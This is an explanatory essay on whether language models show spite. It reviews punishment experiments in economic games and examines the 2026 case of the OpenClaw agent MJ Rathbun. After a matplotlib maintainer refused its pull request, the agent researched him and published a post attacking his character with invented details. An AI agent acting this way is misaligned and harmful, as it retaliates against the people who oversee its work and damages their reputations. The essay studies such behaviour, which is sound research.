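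Neural networks are harder to classify because a disposition they learn in one setting may extend to new ones. A network might press the button because doing so resembles punishments that were rewarded in training, without having the defector's loss as a goal. Macé and colleagues describe how a system might acquire a loose motivation to harm others in certain circumstances early in training, which might later settle into a stable goal. They also allow that the final goal might contain no terminal preference for harm, even if the earlier motivations led to a lot of harmful behaviour. Developers who want to prevent spite would therefore have to change the training before such a goal settles.

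## Language models that pay to punish

Economists study punishment by letting people pay to punish others, for example by rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game or by spending money to reduce a free rider's earnings in a public goods game. In third-party punishment, an observer who has lost nothing can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who treated another person unfairly.

Paying to punish is better evidence of a motive than a statement because the punisher gives something up. In an anonymous game played only once, the punisher can't be deterring others for their own future benefit. Economists change the game to narrow down the remaining motives. They can let an observer punish, since an observer has no injury of their own to avenge, or raise the price to see how much the punishment is worth to the person buying it. If people pay to harm one another when nobody has done anything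 wrong, spite becomes a much more plausible explanation.

Researchers now run the same games with language models. The model reads the rules in a prompt and writes its choice. That choice reveals a motive only if it reflects a preference, rather than a mistake or a habit learned from text, and if the points the model gives up matter to it in some way.

### An observer with ten points to spend

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a third-party punishment game by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. Two players jointly earn 30 points. One, the dictator, keeps between 15 and 20 points, and the other must accept the rest. The participant is an observer with 10 points, who can pay to cut the dictator's earnings to zero. The cost varies at random from 0 to 9 points. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of six splits and ten costs, with new players every time, so punishing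 in one trial could not bring a benefit in the next.

The participants were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of these, o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each model played as 1,017 separate agents. Each agent's prompt gave one human participant's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires, such as one on sensitivity to injustice. People and agents rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, each on a scale from −100 to +100, after seeing the split and again after choosing.

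All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, about 35 times for GPT-3.5 and about 45 times for R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an equal split, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed high through 20:10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more.

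The jump at 16:14 counts against generalised spite. Paying to punish removes the dictator's whole share, so a spiteful observer pays if β times that share is greater than the cost. At a cost of 3, β must exceed 3/15, or 0.2, when the dictator keeps 15 points, and 3/16, or about 0.19, when the dictator keeps 16. A spiteful agent with a fixed β would therefore treat the two dictators almost identically, and if punishment were free it would punish both. A general dislike of inequality doesn't explain the jump either, because punishment at that cost leaves the three players with almost the same points in both cases, 7, 0 and 15 after a 15:15 split and 7, 0 and 14 after a 16:14 split.

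The models may have had a preference for harming people who divide money unfairly, or they may have learned a rule to punish any unequal split. Either would produce the choices that Liu and colleagues observed. A condition in which a computer openly chose the split, like the one Crockett and colleagues used with people, would help distinguish these explanations, because models following a rule about the numbers alone would punish in that condition too.

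### Emotion ratings and cost

Liu and colleagues' main claim is that language models put emotion before cost. When the split was unfair, agents that gave more negative ratings punished more. After controlling for cost, the correlation between rated pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

They then trained a classifier to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the two emotion ratings made before the choice. From its predictions they calculated how much emotion and cost contributed. A positive score means that the factor made punishment more likely, and a negative score means that it made punishment less likely:

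| Participants | Emotion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | 0.142 |

By this measure, emotion outweighed cost in three of the four models. But the agents' emotion ratings depended on how unequal the split was, so the ratings and the unfairness carry much of the same information. The apparent effect of emotion in the classifier may therefore be a response to unfairness.

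Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of unfairness on punishment passed through the emotion rating. At an average cost, the estimate was −0.028 for people, −0.078 for o3-mini, −0.018 for R1, −0.005 for V3 and −0.003 for GPT-3.5. By this analysis, o3-mini was the only one of the four models in which emotion played a larger part than it does in people. Some of the small estimates may be due to the models punishing unfair splits almost every time, which left little variation to explain.

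In a second experiment, which provides the causal evidence, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking the agents about emotion, and the agents punished less. Asking about emotion also made people punish more. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini.

Any extra question might have had this effect, so Liu and colleagues gave 66 people arithmetic problems to answer on the same kind of grid that others used to rate their emotions. The arithmetic did not change how often people punished, and the 76 people who rated their emotions punished slightly more than the arithmetic group. Liu and colleagues report this control only for people, so the increase in the models could come from being asked any question, or from a prompt that hints that a strong reaction is appropriate.

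The experiment does not rule out a pattern inherited from training text, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Once a model has written a very negative rating, it predicts what comes next from text that includes that rating. A model trained on stories in which people describe their anger and then act on it would tend to continue with a punishment. The rating would then influence the choice without describing any state that existed before the question. Evidence of such a state would have to come from inside the model.

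The results support the narrower claim that the models punished unfair splits with little regard for cost, and did so more when asked about emotion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may default to a learned rule such as "punish unfairness". Consistent with this, the classifier predicted between 88% and 99% of the models' choices but only 77% of people's.

### Six points to remove thirty

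*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. In the second-party game, two players start with 100 points each, and each can give 50 to the other, who receives double. Li and Shirado told the model that it had given 50 points and its partner had given nothing. In the third-party game, they told it that Participant B had taken points from Participant C, so that C lost 50 and B gained 30. In both games, the model could do nothing or remove 30 points from the offender, giving up 1 of its own points for every 5 removed.

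Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model. They also asked the models for the lowest offer out of 100 points that they would accept in an ultimatum game. The table gives the results for three of the four pairs:

| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as observer | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 10.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
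| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 21.9 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family but didn't have one consistent effect on punishment. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less in all three games. DeepSeek's R1 punished less than V3 as a victim but more as an observer, and it demanded higher offers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed in the same directions when Li and Shirado switched on its extended thinking.

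The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model in two modes, while the models in the other pairs may also differ in their training. Li and Shirado also varied reasoning directly in GPT-4o. When they made it write 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation rate in a public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. They did not repeat this experiment with punishment.

The model loses 6 points and the offender loses 30, the same ratio as paying 1 point to remove 5. If spite alone explains a payment in these games, β must be above 0.2, so a model with a fixed β would pay in both games or in neither. GPT-4o paid 98 times as an observer and 13 times as a victim. A preference for personal revenge would tend to produce the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect because Participant B took points from someone, while the victim's partner failed to give any.

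Some of these payments may be errors. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that researchers who assume perfect choices may mistake errors in decision-making for preferences. A common formula in economics makes the better option more likely without making it certain:

P(punish) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(30β − 6)))

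Here 30β − 6 is the change in the model's utility from punishing, and λ is the precision of the choice. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and at high λ it almost always picks the better option. A selfish agent (β = 0) punishes about 13% of the time at λ = 0.32, so GPT-4o's 13 payments as a victim may reflect only random error, not a wish to punish. But random error can never make a selfish agent punish more than half the time, so the rates of 98% and 100% need another explanation.

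A fairness norm is one possible explanation. Developers reward models for considerate answers, which may include disapproval of people who take from others. The models' generosity fits this explanation. When Li and Shirado let the models divide 100 points as they liked, GPT-4o gave away 49.6 on average, and even R1 gave 27.6. All six models in the table gave more than the lowest offer they would accept, so none showed the combination of low offers and high demands that Patra and colleagues call spiteful.

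The models may also imitate published experiments. Third-party punishment is a standard game in economics, and its best-known result is that people pay to punish. A model trained on many accounts of the game could give the usual human answer without any preference about how the points are distributed. In a repeated version of their public goods game, Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that they would play again, partly because the models' training data might include the literature on repeated games. An experimenter could test for imitation by keeping the payoffs and replacing the familiar story with an unfamiliar one.

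The prompts allow two further explanations for the punishment. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was "uncertain", so a model might punish to get better treatment later. They also made punishment Option A in both punishment games and cooperation Option A in two others, so a tendency to choose the first option would raise both. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o usually chose Option B when it was the victim.

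Refusing an offer is equally ambiguous. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) describes some agents as acting "vindictively" because they declined the final offer 49.2% of the time and received nothing. No better offer could follow the final round, but a sense of fairness could lead to the same refusals, and the experimenters had also assigned the agents personalities.

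### Punishment that doesn't follow punishment

An agent in a repeated game can retaliate against those who punish it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested for this in six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In the punishment condition, an agent could then assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, so an agent motivated by spite alone would punish only if its β were above one third.

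The option to punish greatly increases cooperation among people. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, it raised average contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the Qwen agents, it lowered that average by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some of the models mainly punished those who had contributed most. Each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model instead punished low contributors more.

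People also sometimes punish generous contributors. One explanation is that free riders who have lost money to punishment take revenge on the cooperators they suspect of punishing them. If the Qwen agents did this, those that received more punishment in one round would deal out more in the next. Teo found almost no such relationship, with correlations from −0.13 to +0.12 across the six model sizes. At 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, agents also punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo concludes that the agents punished reflexively, without retaliating.

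The first-round results are good evidence that those punishments were not revenge. The correlation is much weaker evidence. The punishment prompts that Teo prints include only what each member contributed in the current round, not whether anyone had punished the agent earlier. If these prompts are complete, even an agent with a strong tendency to retaliate would have had no information about earlier punishments to act on, so the correlation would still have been close to zero.

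Even the first-round pattern may not be spite. The agents saw a list of contributions and had to write a number for each member. A small model may have written larger numbers beside larger contributions without working out what the numbers did. With the 7-billion-parameter model, high contributors received less punishment in the first round but more over the whole game, so the pattern isn't stable even within one model.

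Teo also varied the name of the sanction in the prompt, calling it a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", while keeping its price and effect the same. People often respond to such labels. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "community game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". A preference about outcomes alone would not change with the label.

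Contributions in the Qwen groups changed with the label, but harsher words did not consistently reduce them. At 14 billion parameters, agents contributed 10.70 tokens in the final round under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points". At 7 billion, they contributed least under "punishment". Teo therefore attributes the drop in cooperation to the cost of the sanction rather than the word's connotations. However, the agents' choice of targets also varied with the wording, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference about who should lose tokens.

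Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary finding that needs replication. The software that read the agents' answers also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. Teo thinks these false zeros have little effect on the correlations. But random errors usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the false zeros could hide some retaliation.

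The Qwen results also show a limit of the final-round test. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model it was playing the last round, it kept contributing its usual amount in almost every setting. An agent that ignores the end of the game may also keep punishing in the last round, whatever its reason for punishing earlier. Stronger models may behave differently, since Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round.

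### Harm with no wrong to answer

Economists have a purer test of spite in the money-burning game, in which people can spend their own money to destroy someone else's and gain nothing by it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports a version in which human players received £0.40 that they could use to reduce the bonuses of people who had done an earlier task. The experimenters told the players that nobody would profit from the reductions. They designed this version to give players a grievance, since some targets had looked up answers from a language model, but the basic game doesn't require a grievance.

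Nobody seems to have published a money-burning game in which the players are language models. The nearest equivalent is by Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, who tested eight models for behaviour resembling envy. A model chose one of four options, each of which set points for itself and for another model. It could revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen. One set of options was:

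| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A model that chooses B instead of A loses 1 point and takes 5 from the other model, the same trade-off as in Li and Shirado's games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time. If spite were the only possible motive, their β would have to be above 0.2. But B also puts the model ahead of the other, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues had told the models they were in an evaluation scored out of 100. GPT-5-mini's stated reason for choosing B was that A would leave it behind the other model.

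Option C is more informative. Choosing it instead of B lowers both models' scores by 3 points, so the lead stays the same. A wish to finish ahead is therefore no reason to prefer C, and a spiteful agent would prefer it only if its β were above 1. Ramamoorthy and colleagues print one conversation in which a Qwen model switched from A to C, and they call the decision "spite-driven". However, the model switched after the researchers had revealed an aggressive move by the other model, so it may have been retaliating. In another game, a DeepSeek model explained a similar choice as a signal that it would not let others exploit cooperation, which would be deterrence.

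Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, was the most persistent in lowering the other model's score even when this lowered its own. It did so especially in a game where harsher options also improved its relative position, from 2 points behind at A to 5 points ahead at D, so competition could explain the choices. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report averaged scores and selected conversations rather than how often each model chose each option, so it is hard to know how common choices like C were.

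A better test would leave out the evaluation and any mention of who is ahead. It would let the model help or harm the other player, and harm would be free in some trials, as it was when Kimbrough and Reiss tested people.

### What a point costs a model

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants. The most expensive punishment cost them only 0.09 yuan, yet they punished less as the price rose. The language models received no money. A model's points are numbers in a prompt, and unless the experimenter lets the model spend them, they don't affect what happens to it afterwards.

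Points might still work as a cost if a model reliably tries to keep them. This can be added to the formula for spite by giving the model's own points a weight, w, and the other player's losses a separate weight, b:

U = w × own payoff − b × other's payoff

In Li and Shirado's games, the model pays to punish if 30b is greater than 6w, where b is the weight it puts on harming the offender and w is the weight it puts on its own points. Paying therefore shows only that b/w is above 0.2, not that b is large. If a model hardly values its own points, w is close to zero, and a very weak preference for harming the offender or a slight tendency to follow a fairness rule is enough to make it pay. Similarly, a person who spends toy money to punish a cheat hasn't shown much about how badly they want the cheat to suffer.

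We can therefore estimate β only if an agent's choices respond to the cost of punishing. Liu and colleagues found that o3-mini's choices depended on cost nearly as much as people's did. GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost went up, so the cost of its punishments is not useful evidence of the strength of a motive.

Another check is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which should make no difference to a player who only wants the best total. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports prisoner's dilemma games in which models tried to keep their penalties low. Normal and large penalties led to broadly similar play, but models did worse when all the penalties were a tenth of their normal size, so they were responding partly to how the numbers were written. With these small penalties and a prompt in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the units and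 maximised its penalties.

Some models forgo rewards for something else. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes tests in which models could earn coins or spend time with content that they seemed to prefer. One objection is that the models were only choosing between larger and smaller numbers of coins, with no real conflict. The paper replies that different models responded differently, whereas models that simply maximized coins would all have behaved alike. This suggests a way to make punishing require a more meaningful sacrifice. An experimenter could first find out what content a model gives up coins to avoid, and then make it read that content whenever it punishes.

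Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Abels and colleagues estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, first from 15 standard tests and then from three cooperation games. The tests did not consistently predict how the models would play the games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models' play was not just noise. Researchers should therefore check a β measured in a single punishment game against the model's choices in other games before treating it as a stable preference.

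Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, and the preferences the researchers inferred broadly followed the priorities in the instructions. The agents in *Outraged AI* were told to play particular people too, and they behaved less like the human participants when Liu and colleagues repeated the game without these descriptions. Liu and colleagues may therefore have partly measured how a language model portrays someone with a certain sensitivity to injustice, including how much that person would mind losing a few points.

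## The coding agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had refused its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Most of what is known about the case comes from four posts on his website, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a party to the dispute, but he published the agent's activity data and set out the evidence against his own interpretation.

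The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it working with little supervision. Rathbun looked for bugs in scientific software and submitted fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or close.

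Rathbun's pull request to matplotlib would have made a small part of the library faster. Shambaugh closed it because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and found that matplotlib's had the strongest enforcement language and explicitly banned autonomous agents. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and he spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken. He thought this effort would be wasted on an agent that wouldn't stay with the project. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

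Rathbun responded to the closure with a link to a post on its own website, as Willison noted the same week. In the post, about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him elsewhere online. It presented some invented details as facts and called the refusal discrimination. In a second post, "Two Hours of War", it listed the lessons it had drawn, including to fight back.

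The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its website.

### The personality file

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The standard version tells the model that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". The version that Rathbun's operator later published, which Shambaugh reproduces in full, opens by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God". It also encourages the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it urges the agent to push back when necessary and not to let humans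 or AI "bully or intimidate" it.

The file doesn't mention attacking people who refuse the agent's code. One line recommends "charm over cruelty", and a section called "The Only Real Rule" forbids the agent from being an asshole or leaking private information but allows everything else.

The attack seems to break that rule, but the rule leaves the model to decide what counts as being an asshole, and other lines in the file make the attack easier to justify. If the refusal was prejudice, the agent was right, the maintainer was a bully, and a public complaint was pushing back. This plausibly explains how the file might have led to the post, but the published evidence doesn't show which lines had any effect.

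Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, and he found no sign of one here.

The file also contains an invitation for the agent to edit it, so a person may not have written the combative lines. Shambaugh thinks some of them sound human, such as the one that misspells "you're" in "Your a scientific programming God!", while others resemble AI writing. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed.

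If the operator wrote those lines, a person designed the agent's combative manner, even if nobody planned the attack. If the agent wrote them, the manner may have developed gradually. An agent that reads an instruction to have strong opinions might add a line about standing firm to the same file. In the next session it starts from the more assertive version and may go further. What it reads online can also influence each edit, and the operator said that Rathbun spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh calls this possible process a random walk, steered by the starting text and the agent's surroundings.

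### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

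According to the operator, the agent had instructions to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and check GitHub regularly for replies. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as a question about what it had fixed. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

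The operator had also told the agent to blog often and to document its dealings with people on GitHub. The agent was therefore likely to blog about a refused pull request whatever its attitude to the refusal, and only the personal attack needs further explanation.

### Who directed the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing it to or approving the text. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These figures are his judgements, not calculated probabilities.

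Shambaugh's best evidence against a human impostor is the account's GitHub activity. He found that it had operated at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared 8 hours in. (Shambaugh places the pull request within this period, but Manita and Amari date it to Monday, 9 February.) The agent also researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than he thinks a person could have done by hand.

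The activity record is much weaker evidence against the possibility that an operator ordered the attack. In a later interview for Actuarial Review, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. A single message would have been enough to order it. He also points out that the attack reads like AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. This is evidence that the agent wrote the post, but an operator could still have ordered it.

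Two other facts make it less likely that the operator ordered the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble for fun. The operator also had little reason to expect the post to attract much attention.

However, the operator waited six days to come forward, apologised half-heartedly and remained anonymous. They could have sent the agent instructions at any time and may have wanted attention. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two after the story began to spread, which gave its creator a chance to profit from the publicity. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably made it.

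Shambaugh gives two reasons to suspect that a human was posing as the agent. Nobody had seen an agent make this kind of attack before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans pretending to be bots. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* raises the same problem with Moltbook and calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

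Nobody outside the project can check the operator's account. The operator could have invented both the statement and the personality file. The agent published a matching copy of the file, without the last several lines, but the operator could also post on the agent's website. The public has no record of the messages between the operator and the agent, no earlier versions of the file and no information about which model was running at the time.

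The agent's comments are inconclusive. In one, it wrote that the guidance it received about arguing with maintainers came only after the attack, which supports the operator's version. But it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

By Shambaugh's estimate, there is a one in four chance that a person directed the attack or carried it out. If so, that person is the obvious place to look for a motive. Whether the agent had a motive of its own matters most if it acted without a person's direction.

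### Revenge or pressure

The post was retaliation in the neutral sense. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* uses the word "retaliate" in its headline. Calling it revenge would also imply that the agent wanted Shambaugh to suffer because he had wronged it, which is what Macé and colleagues mean by vengefulness.

Several features of the post are consistent with revenge. It followed a refusal, named the person responsible and went beyond the code to his character and private motives. The second post described the episode as a war.

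But an attempt to pressure maintainers would explain the same features. Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. In the post, Rathbun asked readers to judge code on its merits, and damaging a maintainer's reputation could make that maintainer, or others who heard about it, more reluctant to refuse an agent. Rathbun's job was to get fixes into many projects, so it could benefit from weakening resistance to agents even if matplotlib never accepted its code. On this explanation, the harm was a means to an end, as in deterrence.

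The agent's model may also have been continuing a familiar kind of text, without aiming to hurt Shambaugh or change his mind. The agent had a standing instruction to write about its work and a file that encouraged strong opinions, and its model had probably learned from many angry posts by people who felt mistreated. One reader commented under Shambaugh's first post that the attack was a generic "callout" adapted to the situation.

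The agent gave up nothing of known value to publish the post, so we can't judge from its sacrifices how strong any preference for harm was. Its apology is slight evidence against a lasting grudge, but it may have apologized because its operator asked it to be more professional.

### Replaying the refusal

An experimenter could learn more by recreating the situation in a closed copy of GitHub and running it many times. The first step would be to measure how often the agent attacks without any messages from an operator. This would take many runs. Even if 300 runs produced no attack, the true rate could still be about 1%, since

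(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 100,000 agents each received one refusal and 0.1% of them attacked, there would be 100 attacks. The agent in the Rathbun case could therefore have acted alone even if most replays ended without an attack.

If attacks happened often enough to compare rates, the experimenter could remove one line of the personality file at a time. If 20% of runs led to an attack with the full file but only 2% did without "Don't stand down", that line would be responsible for most of the attacks, at least in combination with the rest of the file. Removing the instruction to blog would test whether the agent would go out of its way to find another place to publish.

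The wording of the refusal also matters. Shambaugh could have closed the request because the speed gain depended on the machine, without mentioning that the contributor was an AI. Whether the agent still attacked would show if an obstacle to its task was enough to trigger an attack or if its behaviour depended on perceived discrimination.

These changes would help identify the cause of the attack, but separating revenge from pressure requires changes to what an attack could achieve. The explanations make different predictions:

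| Change to the situation | Pressure | Revenge | Routine blogging in a combative style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects have permanently stopped accepting code from agents | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| The agent can write only in a private log that nobody will read | No attack | No attack | Same hostile text |
| A colleague accepts the code before the agent writes anything | No attack | Possible attack | A post, probably less hostile |

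As in the final-round test, the agent would have to take these facts into account. The experimenter could check this by asking the agent beforehand what an attack could still accomplish.

Apparently nobody has published a replay of the case. Any replay would be approximate, because the operator used several models and the file may have changed before it was published. But a researcher could run the same scenario with a range of models, and a result that held for most of them would probably apply to Rathbun too.

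### The motive as part of a character

One could instead accept that the post expressed a wish to hurt Shambaugh but attribute the wish to a character the model was playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed this view for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A language model continues text, so if the text so far describes a character and contains the start of a conversation, a plausible continuation is whatever that character would say next. The model can draw on all the characters in its training data, including those in novels, screenplays and news stories. Shanahan and his colleagues write that, with suitable prompting, it may play a rejected lover or an AI that attacks humans to protect itself.

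Rathbun's file described a brilliant programmer who refuses to be bullied. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, the model could treat that as the next event in the character's story. Many stories about unrecognised talent include a gatekeeper motivated by envy, so the post's accusations may have come from such stories rather than evidence about Shambaugh.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for sampling words from it, from the simulacra, the characters it generates. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the model plays it convincingly. The simulator has no goals of its own, so it isn't using the characters to pursue any.

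They compare the character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model may only give answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the player regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object. An experimenter could study a motive the same way, by asking the agent a hundred times, from the same point, why it wrote the post. If half the answers were about getting the code accepted and half about teaching Shambaugh a lesson, the agent probably hadn't settled on either. Consistent answers would be less informative, since one explanation might just be the easiest to invent afterwards.

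An agent can also commit to something by writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could record its secret object in notes that the player can't see, and OpenClaw agents keep files between sessions. A written plan to damage Shambaugh's reputation would be evidence of such a commitment, but the published files don't include one.

The 2023 paper is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their account applies after reinforcement learning, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. They still recommend describing models trained this way as role-playing, partly because earlier research found that some training from human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

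The view can extend to models with further training if we suppose that this training makes one character, usually a helpful assistant, much more stable than the rest. The combative Rathbun might then be a temporary role that the file gave the assistant, or it might show how the assistant responds to refusals in general. Replaying the episode with a neutral file would help to distinguish these possibilities.

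Shambaugh calls it "true but irrelevant" that such agents are only playing characters. He argues that it doesn't matter whether a man who breaks into a house is a career criminal or someone trying out the lifestyle. Shanahan and colleagues largely agree about the danger. They write that a model with access to email, social media or a bank account can cause real harm by playing a part, and that a victim who had sent it money would find little comfort in knowing it was only playing a part.

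Shanahan and colleagues' view may even make the danger seem greater. They think that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", so there is no better-behaved person behind the character who could step in, as a human actor playing a villain could if someone were about to get hurt.

Whether the hostility belongs to a character or to the model itself affects how to prevent the harm, though not the harm itself. If the file created a hostile character, the operator can remove it by changing the file, and developers can train models to resist playing such characters. If the model has a stable preference for harming people who refuse it, that preference should appear with many different files, and a politer file might only hide it. The apology fits a shallow character better than a lasting preference, especially if five words from the operator were enough to prompt it, but it is uncertain which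 came first.

### ChatGPT in real quarrels

An experiment with ChatGPT offers some evidence that hostile context can produce hostile output without a file like Rathbun's. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT would match other people's rudeness, as humans tend to, despite training that discourages abusive language. They used transcripts of YouTube videos showing five real arguments over parking spaces.

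At each step, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 the latest human remark and the whole argument up to that point. They asked it for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another and had it explain each choice. This produced an AI version of every argument, which they could compare with what the people had said.

They scored each remark for rudeness, giving 2 points for a conventional insult or threat, 1 for each rude or negative word, and 1 for the use of "you", and then adjusted for length. Before that adjustment, "idiot" scores 3 and "you idiot" scores 4.

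Tantucci and Culpeper found that people were ruder than ChatGPT overall, by about half a point per remark (95% credible interval 0.08 to 0.97). ChatGPT used more sarcasm and other indirect insults, which appeared in 27% of its remarks and 9% of the human ones. In one argument, a driver threatened to splatter a man's glasses over his face. The man swore at him in the human dialogue, while ChatGPT had the man mock the driver as a "real tough guy".

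ChatGPT's remarks also became ruder as the arguments went on. Its score rose by an estimated 0.08 points per turn (credible interval 0.01 to 0.14), or a little over 1 point in 15 turns. In one later exchange, it had a speaker threaten to scratch the other's car with a key. It was occasionally ruder than the real participants. One woman had joined an argument by saying "Excuse me" and asking a man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to "get a grip".

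In its press release for the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, Lancaster University says that AI systems can "learn to seek revenge". The experiment can't support that claim, because nobody had insulted ChatGPT and its task was to predict what an angry person would plausibly say. A novelist who writes a convincing quarrel isn't taking revenge on anyone. Tantucci and Culpeper themselves write that their human metaphors for ChatGPT's output are not meant to attribute agency to it.

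The rise in rudeness is also hard to interpret. Tantucci and Culpeper think the conversation overrode ChatGPT's safeguards as it grew longer. But their earlier work on the same arguments found that the human speakers became ruder too, so ChatGPT may simply have been matching the latest remark. The statistical model includes the turn number but not how rude the previous remark was. A fairer test would hold the last remark constant and vary only the history before it. The study also had no calm arguments of similar length for comparison.

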